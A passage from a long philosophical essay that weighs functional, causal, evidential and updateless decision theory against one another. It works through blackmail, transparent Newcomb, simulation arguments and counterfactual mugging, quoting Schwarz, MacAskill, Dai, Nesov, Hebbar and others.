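Refusing costs less on average than paying as long as the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than 0.1 per cent of those who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares set this error rate at 0.09 per cent, so a functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the letter. They then say that she would pay if the rate were 0.011 per cent, which appears to be a slip for 0.11 per cent. Refusing would cost 1,100 on average at 0.11 per cent, but only 110 at 0.011 per cent, so she would still refuse at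 the rate they give.

In a population of one million agents who would pay and one million who would refuse, all the payers receive letters and lose $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. Among the refusers, 900 receive letters and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $900 million. The refusers are better off by an average of $100, but each of those 900 could have saved $999,000 by paying. An agent who has the letter and is about to refuse knows that she is one of the 900. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that she refuses "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly".

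Schwarz considers an agent who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks that of course she should pay. If she were someone who doesn't pay, she probably wouldn't have received the threat, but he asks how that is relevant now that she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

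A reader of Schwarz's post objects that FDT also recommends paying if the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing a $1 demand only when the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million. Schwarz agrees that the answer depends on the error rate but replies that a blackmailer could be that reliable.

Another reader argues that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, the situation in which FDT does worse is impossible, because nobody who would refuse ever receives a letter. Schwarz answers that he had fallible predictors in mind. He also finds it odd that, in the infallible case, FDT evaluates refusing only by situations in which no letter comes and the agent has nothing to refuse. An agent who did receive a letter from an infallible blackmailer could conclude that she was going to pay, whatever theory she believed.

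Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations insane in this case, in transparent Newcomb and in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Neither twin knows the other's choice, so he is rejecting more than the rule about observations. A follower of time-slice FDT could agree with him about the letter and still cooperate with her twin. Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

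He also suggests designing agents to resist blackmail by changing what they care about. An agent with a strong enough sense of pride would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than submit. Refusing is then the best act by her present preferences, so even a causal decision theorist would recommend it. This is a synchronic justification, but it doesn't help an agent who cares only about the money.

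### What the agent would have seen

Yudkowsky and Soares's most direct reply is that if the agent's output had been different, she would probably have seen something different. They address this reply to the agent in front of the box. She is supposed to choose based on what would happen if she acted differently, and she can have beliefs about that now. Suppose she believes that B would be empty if she took both boxes. Then leaving A is best in her own view, and DiGiovanni's standard doesn't rule it out.

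The difficulty is that "what would happen if" can mean two things. Schwarz considers an agent who sees that B is empty and asks what would happen if she took it and left A. He says that she would get an empty box, by the normal rules of English. He allows that if the predictor is highly reliable, we can also hear the question in a way that lets the past vary with the choice, on which she would get a million. But he thinks the first reading is more natural, especially when the predictor is less reliable.

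Both readings make sense, so the disagreement is about which one should guide a choice. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, an agent who supposes that she takes both boxes and finds B empty is making a forecast that she can check by opening the box. An agent who sees that B is full knows that if she takes both, she will get $1,001,000. She can still use the supposition in which B is empty to work out how the prediction depends on her function, but no longer to forecast what she will get.

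### Precommitment and the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares also give three arguments for leaving box A in transparent Newcomb. The first is that if precommitting is rational, so is predictably acting as though one had precommitted. The second is that the correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises agents to stop following it in future problems. The third is that a functional decision theorist holding a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT even temporarily, because she believes an algorithm that made such switches would attract more blackmail.

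The agent wishes to be bound before she knows what the predictor has done. The point about self-endorsement also concerns that earlier agent, since CDT recommends the change only for future problems. A causal decision theorist who is looking at a full box therefore endorses her theory's advice about that box. MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own causal effects. On this view, being a person who pays the driver can be best even though paying, when the time comes, is the wrong act.

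The argument from the value of information relies on a widely accepted principle in economics that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An evidential decision theorist violates this principle when she pays for a blindfold. If the predictor's forecast takes the blindfold into account, an agent who wears one faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem and can expect 990,000. Without it she can expect only 11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to 979,000 to her. A functional decision theorist leaves box A with or without the blindfold, so she has no use for one.

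But information usually can't hurt an agent because she is free to ignore it and the world doesn't respond to how she would use it. Here the predictor does respond to that. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing B full does badly because the predictor foresees this, and the loss occurs before she looks. Once she has seen a full box, she can use the information to take an extra $1,000 without risk, and a blindfold can no longer help her. The argument also doesn't apply in the same way to a causal decision theorist, because she takes both boxes whether or not she can see.

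### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from utility gives the other two "their teeth". People would plausibly endorse binding or blindfolding themselves if they needed to do so to get more utility. The argument is that leaving A works, because followers of CDT and EDT almost always find B empty and followers of FDT almost always find it full. An agent therefore does better on average by following FDT. Everyone can agree that it would be good news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

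The usual answer is that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems do this. A problem could reward people for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make doing so a good rule. But they consider transparent Newcomb fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent would do, not to how she decides. They believe FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems, though they admit they can't yet define fairness formally. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist wouldn't call even ordinary Newcomb's problem fair, since the payoff depends partly on what is in box B, which she can't control.

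Schwarz also points out that success can be measured in two ways. If we compare agents in the same situation, those who follow CDT do better. They get $1,001,000 from two full boxes where a functional decision theorist gets $1,000,000, and they lose much less when threatened. If we also count how often agents get into each situation, functional decision theorists often do better. Schwarz thinks it is somewhat more adequate to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however those problems came about, but admits he can't prove this.

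The argument from utility uses the second measure. An engineer can use it to decide which agent to build, and a person can use it to decide what to become before anyone predicts her. MacAskill similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be asking which decision procedure would serve an agent best over her life, while CDT and EDT are theories about which act is right. The best procedure also depends on the world the agent lives in. MacAskill says that if people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow a different one.

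Demski proposed a more exact standard: FDT should do well in expected utility as judged by the prior for the problem. MacAskill objects with an example. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. The prior favours avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the prior is for judging policies, and that the policy of eating whichever sandwich you turn out to like does better on the prior than always eating avocado. This reply works for the sandwiches, because the best policy there recommends the same choice as the best act given what you have learned, but it doesn't help with the full box, where the two recommend different choices.

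MacAskill's version of the parent's question shows that the argument fails once the parent knows what is in the boxes. If the predictors were long dead and he didn't know what was in the opaque boxes, he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT. If he did know and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, because she would then leave with an extra $1,000. In transparent Newcomb, the daughter can see the money herself, so she knows what her father knows. She also wants what he wants for her, so a defender of FDT has to explain why she should leave the $1,000 that he hopes she will take.

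## The reply that the agent might be the prediction

The daughter in MacAskill's example knows what her father knows only if the box she is looking at is the real one. Suppose the predictor predicted the agent's choice by running a detailed simulation of her, showing it two full boxes and recording what it took. The simulation saw exactly what the agent sees now. So an agent who sees a full box can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation whose choice determines whether the real agent gets the money. If she is the simulation, leaving A will cause the predictor to fill the real box B.

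A causal decision theorist can accept this reason for leaving A. The agent conditions on everything she sees, and her choice has its effect afterward. She sees a full box, but she can't be certain that the real B is full, because if she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled it yet. DiGiovanni's objection and MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs both assume that she is certain the real B is full. An agent reading the note about the bomb would have the same doubt.

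Several people thought of the argument independently. The statistician Radford Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), says that he wrote a paper on it twenty years earlier and that the journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), offered it as a way to take one box while believing that the future doesn't affect the past.

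### The causal calculation

Let p be the probability the agent gives to being the simulation. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, taking one box gains the real agent 1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation and loses 1,000 if she is the real agent. On balance it gains

p × 1,000,000 − (1 − p) × 1,000

This is positive whenever p is above 1/1,001 (just under 0.001). *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through the case where p is one half and finds that one-boxing comes out $499,500 ahead.

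The transparent version changes the figures slightly. A real agent who finds B empty will take the $1,000 from A. If she would leave A when she saw that B was full, filling B is therefore worth only $999,000 to her. The threshold for p above which leaving A is better is then exactly 0.001.

The agent can also learn about p by looking into the boxes. Suppose she expects to take both, and the predictor never makes a mistake. The real B will then be empty, and only the simulation will ever see a full one. If she sees a full box, she should conclude that she is the simulation, in which case she does much better by leaving A. If she instead expects to leave A, both she and the simulation see a full box. She can then give each possibility a probability of one half, and leaving A is still best. Causal decision theorists call a choice ratifiable if it remains the best one when the agent expects to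 make it, so only leaving A is ratifiable here. If the predictor's assistant misfills the real box 1 per cent of the time, an agent who expects to take both and sees a full box should still be about 99 per cent sure that she is the simulation.

Neal uses the argument to answer Nozick's point in favour of two-boxing. Nozick argued that a friend who could see into both boxes would advise you to take both, so you should take both even if the friend can't speak to you. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will tell you to take one box.

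### Experience, loyalty and evidence

The argument assumes that the simulation has experiences like the agent's. Neal says this follows from functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can reason that because she is conscious, she is not a computer program. But she would need to be very sure. If she thinks it only 1 per cent likely that a simulation would be conscious, and splits that 1 per cent evenly between being the simulation and being the real agent, p is 0.005 and taking one box still gains her about $4,000 in the ordinary problem.

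The simulation must also care about the real agent's payoff. An agent who wants money for herself does best by taking both boxes if she is real, and also if she is simulated and the simulation runs long enough for her to open them. Being unsure which she is therefore gives her no reason to leave A. Neal suggests that the simulation might feel sympathy for the real agent, or that the agent might already have meant to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, presents the same argument and concedes that it may fail at this point.

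In the comments on his free will lecture, *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Aaronson says that the possibility of being the simulation should change what you do but not your goal, which is still for the real you to get the money. On this view, it doesn't matter if the simulation vanishes as soon as it chooses. But he notices that this conflicts with Adam Elga's puzzle, in which Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will punish the duplicate unless it surrenders. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate, and the argument that he should surrender assumes that each of them cares about his own fate. Aaronson suggests that the cases may differ because Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what the simulation would want for itself.

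If the agent cares about the real person's money, this is one of her present preferences, so Hedden could accept a reason based on it. But she has to care about that person even if she herself is the prediction. An agent who simply wants to be rich may not have this preference.

Finally, the agent must be unable to rule out that she is the simulation. Pinching herself won't help, as Aaronson points out, because the simulation would do and feel the same. Weak evidence won't help much either, because if she starts with p at one half, she would need evidence about 1,000 times more likely to appear in reality than in the simulation before she should take both boxes.

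The agent's conclusion also depends on what the predictor shows the simulation. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers several possibilities. If the predictor simulates only the agent's response to an empty box, an agent who sees a full box knows she is real and can take both boxes. If the predictor runs one simulation with B full and another with B empty, the post puts the probability of being in a simulation at two thirds. That figure is correct before the agent looks. If she would leave A, seeing B full rules out the simulation with B empty, and the probability falls to one half.

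### Predictors who simulate nobody

The agent has no causal reason to leave A if the forecast came from a proof about her source code or a rough psychological model, because neither contains anyone she might be. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for instance, an agent who knows how the driver judges people can be sure she isn't part of the driver's prediction.

Neal replies that anyone who wants to treat Newcomb's problem as a paradox should at least suggest how such accurate predictions are possible without simulation or backward causation. Aaronson argues that they aren't possible, because you could base your choice on anything in your memory. He imagines someone who remembers being scolded at summer camp for hiding candy bars, counts the letters in a few words from the memory, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this person reliably, the predictor would have to reproduce the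 whole train of thought.

But most people don't choose by counting letters. Readers of Aaronson's post object that a predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. One adds that if the simulation argument became famous, the predictor could just check whether a person had heard of it and accepted it. The predictor could then easily predict people who found the argument convincing without simulating them, so they would no longer have the causal reason that convinced them.

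In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron who can't work out what you would draw if asked but can easily work out whether you will take one box. You, as a whole person who has felt the wind on your face, never existed inside Omicron's prediction, but your decision algorithm for this simple problem may have. Soares thinks this algorithm, not the whole person, controls what comes after each of its instances. A functional decision theorist can therefore take one box with Omicron even if she is certain that she is not the prediction.

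Even an exact simulation might not require a second observer. Stuart (2020) reports in *Outside the Box* on work by the physicist Patrick Hayden and his student Noah Shutty on counterfactual quantum computation, which infers what a computation would return without running it. They argue that a predictor could use this method to learn the result of a simulation without creating a conscious copy of the agent. An agent who knew this would lose her causal reason to take one box, but the prediction would still depend on what her function returns.

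Cooper and colleagues consider whether the agent should identify with the prediction even when it isn't a simulation. If something is certain to act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself. They develop a method for assigning probabilities to her being each thing in the world that depends on her policy. The method needs only a function that gives the behaviour of each of these things for every policy she might have.

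This extends the argument to many more predictors but makes it rely more on subjunctive dependence. To apply the method, the agent must already know how the prediction varies with her policy, which a functional decision theorist must also know. Cooper and colleagues note that infinitely many probability assignments satisfy their definition, and all of them permit the same policies. Because the agent can choose so freely among them, her probability seems less like a belief about who she is than a way of tracking what depends on her.

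### How likely she is to be the simulation

When a simulation does exist, the probability p that the agent is the simulation depends on a disputed question about how to count observers. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor with 75 per cent accuracy who tosses a coin. On tails she simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads she fills box B at random. The agent's position resembles that of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Halfers keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the simulation and the real agent, so p is 1/4. Thirders give equal probability to each of the three positions the agent might be in, so p is 1/3. One-boxing gains about $249,250 on the halfer view and $332,667 on the thirder view.

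Halfers and thirders can choose differently when simulation is unlikely. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability s and otherwise ignores how she chooses. Then p is s/2 for a halfer and s/(1 + s) for a thirder. In the standard Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who is a thirder takes one box when s is above 0.001, exactly as a functional decision theorist does, while a halfer does so only when s is above about 0.002. If a full box B held $10,000 instead of a million, the thirder would need s to be above 0.1 and the halfer above about 0.18.

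The agreement between thirders and functional decision theorists has a general explanation. Cooper and colleagues build on a theorem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about problems in which all the dependence comes from exact copies. In such problems, the policy that is best in advance is always ratifiable for a causal decision theorist who is a thirder. A comment on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* argues that an evidential decision theorist needs the halfer's probabilities to get the same result. She already treats her choice as evidence about what her copy does, so if she also gave extra weight to worlds with more copies, she would count the simulation twice and take one box whenever s was above about 0.0005.

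An agent who chose her view of probability to match the best policy would be assuming the conclusion she wanted to justify. Thirders can instead appeal to the fact that there are more wakings after tails. With the usual payoffs, the dispute affects her choice only if she thinks simulation is very unlikely.

### Two decisions or one

A reader of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objects that the simulation argument brings in backward causation under another name by having the agent control two places at once. Neal replies that you can treat the real agent and the simulation as two people making two decisions. Someone may know from family lore that she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and this kind of ignorance doesn't undermine causal decision theory. Cooper and colleagues say the agent can influence either her physical choice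 or the prediction, depending on whether she is the real agent or the simulation, whereas on the logical approach she influences both.

Treating the decisions as separate can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose that in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs two simulations and fills box B only if both take one box. An agent who is certain that every other instance of her will take both boxes has no reason to take one. If she is a simulation, the other simulation will keep B empty whatever she does, and if she is real, taking one box loses her $1,000. Taking both is therefore ratifiable, although taking one is also ratifiable and much better. A functional decision theorist avoids this problem because she supposes a single output for all three instances. The bad outcome does, however, depend on the agent being nearly certain that the other simulation will take both boxes. If her probability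 of being a simulation is two thirds, she should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 0.05 per cent chance that the other simulation will.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that this reply doesn't always work for causal reasoning. If the behaviour of something in the world can jump as the agent's policy changes, then in some problems the best policy is not ratifiable under any reasonable assignment of probabilities to who she is.

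The simulation argument therefore replaces the argument from subjunctive dependence where it applies, but does little to support it. A causal decision theorist can accept the simulation argument while rejecting step 4, because she never claims that the real agent settles an earlier prediction. She also doesn't need to ignore the full box she sees. Barnett, following Lewis, holds that a simulation is one way of making a prediction, so a decision theory should count the agent's link to a predictor if and only if it counts her link to a simulation. Even if that is right, the causal reason to take one box against a simulator doesn't carry over to every accurate predictor, because it depends on the possibility that the agent is the simulation, and an agent who knows that the predictor used a proof can rule that out. To justify leaving A in that case, she still needs subjunctive dependence and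 a reason to set aside what she sees.

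## When the observed fact does not depend on the agent's choice

In transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent's decision function helped bring about the fact that tempts her to keep the money. She can argue that if her output had been different, she probably wouldn't be looking at a full box or standing in the city. In counterfactual mugging, she has to decide whether to pay because of what a predictor would have done if a coin had landed the other way. She can't make the same argument there, because the coin flip doesn't depend on her output, even though the predictor's forecast does.

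### The coin and the prediction

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid when asked. Omega explains all this after the toss, tells her that she has lost, and asks for the $100.

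Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent had never heard of the game, so she couldn't have arranged a penalty for refusing, and she will never meet Omega again. For readers who believe that a quantum coin lands both ways in different branches of the universe, he adds that this coin lands the same way in almost every branch, so hardly anyone receives the reward.

Dai uses the problem as the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In Dai's version, an AI starts with $100, Omega asks for the money on heads, and the reward comes on tails. Shortened a little, the program is:

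```
balance = 100
if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give":
    balance = balance - 100
if coin == "tails" and Omega_predict(S, "heads") == "give":
    balance = balance + 10000
```

Suppose that Omega never makes mistakes. If S returns "give" on the input "heads", the AI ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails. If S returns "refuse", it has $100 either way. On average, the two outputs are worth:

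Give: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

But once the coin has landed heads, giving leaves the AI with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible. Dai requires only that choosing "give" make the prediction "give" sufficiently more likely. Paying costs $100 if the coin lands heads, and each percentage point that paying adds to the chance of the reward is worth $100 if it lands tails. So paying is better on average if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, it has to be right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

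One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* suggests a more ordinary case. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so a friend buys a ticket for you. It loses, and the friend asks for $100. Another reader thinks you owe the money, but others point out that you have a friendship to look after and want to encourage such favours. The friend has also spent $100 on your behalf. These reasons all concern actual past or future events, and the agent who meets Omega has no such reasons.

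### What each rule does with the coin

An agent who conditions on everything she has observed refuses to pay. So does an agent who forgets only what is downstream of her choice, even though she leaves box A behind and pays the driver. When she supposes that her output is "refuse", she lets the payment and Omega's prediction change with it. The coin isn't downstream of her output, and neither is the request, since Omega asks for money on heads whatever it predicts. She therefore goes on assuming that the coin landed heads, in which case Omega never acts on the prediction. Of the three rules for observations, only never conditioning leads her to pay:

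| Rule | Value of giving | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on every observation | 0 | 100 | refuse |
| Forget only what is downstream | 0 | 100 | refuse |
| Never condition | 5,050 | 100 | give |

The argument for forgetting an observation doesn't apply to the coin in counterfactual mugging, because how the coin landed doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The argument works for the hitchhiker because she can't consistently suppose both that she wouldn't pay an infallible driver and that she is still in town. An agent facing Omega can consistently suppose that she refuses to pay and that the coin still landed heads, in which case she would keep her money.

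*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) makes the difference precise through its definition of observation. An agent can safely assume a fact if two conditions hold. Her choice must not affect whether the fact is true, and if the fact is false, her choice must not affect anything she cares about. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can safely assume that it is raining. The full box fails the first condition. The coin meets it but fails the second, because the agent's answer to a request on heads affects what she receives on tails.

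Forgetting downstream facts deals only with failures of the first condition. But the definition doesn't prove that an agent who assumes the coin landed heads is making a mistake, because the second condition depends on what she cares about. The coin satisfies that condition if she doesn't care what would have happened on tails.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging but does not involve Omega. Alice receives a random card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how she reasons, then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that a hidden card is High and she loses a dollar on it, so she loses an average of 50 cents a game. Once Alice is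 holding a Low card, though, showing it saves her 25 cents. Her choice doesn't affect which card she was dealt, so an agent who forgets only facts downstream of her choice shows the card, while an updateless agent keeps it hidden.

An agent who never conditions must also consider predictors she hasn't met. A reader of Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Being someone who pays gains her an average of $4,950 × (1 − p) from Omega and loses her an average of $10,000 × p from No-mega, so it is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.33. If p is 0.4, she refuses to pay Omega for the sake of No-mega's reward, even though she can see that she has met Omega.

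In a symmetric version of the problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. This version looks better for the defender, because payers always come out $9,900 ahead and refusers always get nothing. But when the coin lands heads, the agent's reward depends on what she would have done on tails. If that is a separate output of her function, refusing still leaves her $100 richer than paying would, and she is in a kind of prisoner's dilemma with the person she would have been on tails.

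If her answers on heads and tails are a single output, dependence alone gives her a reason to pay. She can know that the coin landed heads and still expect her choice to get her the $10,000. This reasoning doesn't apply to Nesov's problem, where she gets no reward on heads whatever she does.

The simulation argument does carry over. Suppose that on tails Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed heads. An agent who hears this might be the simulation. If she is, the real coin landed tails and paying wins the real agent $10,000. So if she cares about the real agent's money and the probability that she is the simulation is above about 1 per cent, she has a causal reason to pay. If she knows that Omega didn't simulate anyone, she loses this reason.

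### From timeless to updateless decision theory

The history of these theories also suggests that dependence and updatelessness are separate ideas. Yudkowsky had developed timeless decision theory before Dai's post appeared, and he summarized it later the same month in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Like a functional decision theorist, an agent who follows it sets the output of her computation in a graph and works out what would follow. She picks the act A that maximizes this sum over outcomes O:

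Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

U is utility, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". P is her current probability, which already reflects what she has learned. Yudkowsky lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems the theory solves, so it apparently lets her suppose that her arrival in town, which depends on her output, did not happen.

The theory doesn't solve counterfactual mugging. In July 2009, Yudkowsky listed it, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, among the problems for which he had no general theory. He thought the agent should obviously pay, because an agent that expected such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, but had no formal way to do this. When a reader later suggested that his formula covered the case, he disagreed. An agent that knows how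 the coin landed, and whose decision has no influence on it, will give the other outcome a negligible probability and so ignore what Omega would have done.

Dai's procedure never updates probabilities on an observation. Dai credited Nesov with the idea of solving the problem by not updating, and claimed only to have explained it more clearly. Gary Drescher had argued for something similar in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see that the large box is empty. He thought she should still give up the $1,000, judging by the probabilities she had before she looked. Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on what might be a solution, but thought the algorithm, taken at face value, was very hard to accept, even for him.

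Yudkowsky already had a detailed theory of dependence and was sure that the agent should pay, but he couldn't derive that conclusion from the theory. FDT, which he and Soares published eight years later, contains both ideas.

### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, and Omega asks for $100 because it is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent who would have paid on learning that it was even. Before anyone calculates the digit, this bet looks as good as the one on the coin. But unlike the coin, which could have landed on its other side, the digit could never have been odd.

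If the digit were odd, Omega would have to work out what the agent would do if it were even, even though an even digit would then be impossible. Nesov proposes that Omega find the place in the agent's program that calculates whether the digit is odd, put the opposite answer there, and run the rest of the code. In the discussion under the post, Dai objects that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if a truth of arithmetic were false. Omega's result would be more or less arbitrary, because it would depend on the details of Omega's own code. But Omega can objectively determine what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, by running her program on that input.

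The problem makes sense on this second reading, but the agent still has no influence over the digit, and forgetting downstream facts doesn't make her pay. Hebbar acknowledges this in *Operationalizing FDT*, where an agent who follows the proposed theory does not pay unless she separately adopts what Hebbar calls commitment-style logical updatelessness.

Hebbar's agent learns from logical arguments but not from observations, so it should pay Omega when the outcome depends on a coin toss and refuse when it depends on a digit the agent has worked out in its head. If the agent read the same digit from a calculator's display, it should pay, provided it had thought odd and even equally likely beforehand. To pay in all three cases, it would have to use the probabilities it had before doing the calculation. Hebbar explains acting on such probabilities, in the example of burning $10, by saying that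 you would have wanted to commit yourself when you were still ignorant. The argument from controlling an algorithm was meant to replace this appeal to commitment.

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, you are writing a program that will meet Omega, whose request for payment depends on the millionth digit of pi, which you can't calculate. Deciding whether the program should pay is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. You should take the bet, so the program should pay. An AI that always agreed with such earlier judgements would keep paying even when the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

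Someone who would pay Omega over a coin may well hesitate here, because she would be giving up $100 for the sake of an outcome she can prove impossible. Yet her output affects neither the digit nor the coin, so the two are alike with respect to dependence. If she pays over the coin but not the digit, she needs a reason to treat ignorance of arithmetic differently from ignorance of the world, and subjunctive dependence doesn't supply one.

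### Double counting across copies

Hebbar's other reason for never conditioning is the double counting by the woman who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. If she reasons as a thirder and believes that her choice settles what she does at every waking, she expects to gain from the bet that wins $1 at each waking after tails and loses $3 after heads:

2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 ≈ 0.33

The bet loses her money on average because she has counted the second waking twice. She will risk losing up to $4 if the coin lands heads to win $1 at each waking if it lands tails, when she should risk no more than $2.

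This is a real problem for anyone who accepts that she settles the output of every instance of her function, and it arises in a calculation the woman makes at a single moment. Steps 1 to 4 lead her to count both wakings in her winnings, so she has to stop counting them in the probability. She could do this by never conditioning on observations, a policy that would also make an agent pay Omega.

She could also avoid double counting by conditioning on the fact that she wakes at least once and ignoring how many times. Since she wakes at least once however the coin lands, the probability of tails stays at one half, and she declines the bet. An agent who meets Omega could follow the same rule. If Omega hasn't simulated her, somebody hears that the coin landed heads only if it did, so conditioning on the fact that somebody has heard this rules out tails, and she keeps her $100. To avoid double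 counting, an agent has to stop giving extra weight to possibilities with more copies of her, but she doesn't have to set aside how a coin landed.

Hebbar considers a fix of roughly this kind for evidential decision theory and finds it philosophically suspicious, but tentatively adopts it for FDT for lack of a better one. One reader asks why giving up conditioning should seem unfortunate if it removes the problem so easily. An agent who already wants to be updateless may well count this as an advantage. But it offers little help to someone deciding whether to hand over the $100, because the woman's difficulty comes from waking twice, and the agent who meets Omega makes only one decision.

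### Caring about both runs of the program

A defender of UDT can answer that what the agent cares about now gives her a reason to pay. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program, S, that contains a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they might all run. S returns the output that leads to the best set of runs. It can ignore a program that its output doesn't affect without setting that program's probability to zero.

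An agent of this kind still learns from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and for each draw the AI has to state the probability that the ball will be red. If the first ball is red, the AI gives a probability of 4/9 for the second, as it would by conditioning. Its answer after one red ball affects its score only in sequences that begin with red, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of these.

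In counterfactual mugging, the AI's goal is to maximize half its balance after the heads run plus half its balance after the tails run. Its response to "heads" affects both balances. It can be certain that the coin landed heads and still give up the $100, because doing so adds $10,000 to its balance in the other run, which it cares about equally. The defender can interpret the two halves as measures of how much the AI cares about each run, which learning the result of the toss doesn't have to change. The defender can therefore deny that the AI is using probabilities it has abandoned.

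This makes paying the best act by her present preferences, so she doesn't need a past resolution to justify it. Hedden's view allows a justification based on present preferences. Dependence is still necessary, since an agent who cared about both runs but thought she could affect only the one she was in would keep her $100. But it isn't sufficient, because an agent who cares only about the money she will actually have cares only about the heads run, and would refuse if she followed Dai's procedure.

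It is harder to say whether anyone should care about the tails run. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers the view that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities represent how much one cares about each. On that view somebody does receive the $10,000, but if only one world is real, the agent gives up her money and nobody gains. Even people who believe in other worlds may care more about what happens to them in this one. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that UDT "solves" the problem of values tied to one's own position only by an implicit assumption, and is no longer sure that the theory is on the right track. A person with such values can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about controlling an algorithm and still keep the $100 after seeing the coin land heads.

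## Choosing for other observations and other times

If the argument from controlling an algorithm works, an agent who sees x determines what her decision function returns on x. But a policy also covers what the function returns on some other observation y. Step 3 concerns repeated runs on the same input, so it doesn't link her choice on x to the output on y.

In footnotes to their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless prefer that the agent choose policies. A defender of updateless policy choice has to explain why an agent who has seen only x may also choose what to do on seeing y.

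### Two copies who must choose differently

Dai's original theory had this gap because the program S, on receiving X, compared the results of returning different outputs on X alone. Dai published a correction in 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. In a passage that *UDT1.01* quotes, he explains that he had assumed the best overall strategy would result if each instance chose its best output, because the theory accounts for logical correlations between instances. He had since found an apparent counterexample.

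Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each knows her own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

Suppose copy 1 sets only her output on "1", and let r be her probability that the function returns A on "2". In total, the copies can expect:

A: 20 × (1 − r)

B: 20 × r

If she has no idea what the other copy will do, r is one half and both options are worth 10. Copy 2 is in the same position. If both break ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. Copy 1 might instead reason that they think alike, so copy 2 will return whatever she returns. Then both options are worth 0, and she still has no reason to prefer either.

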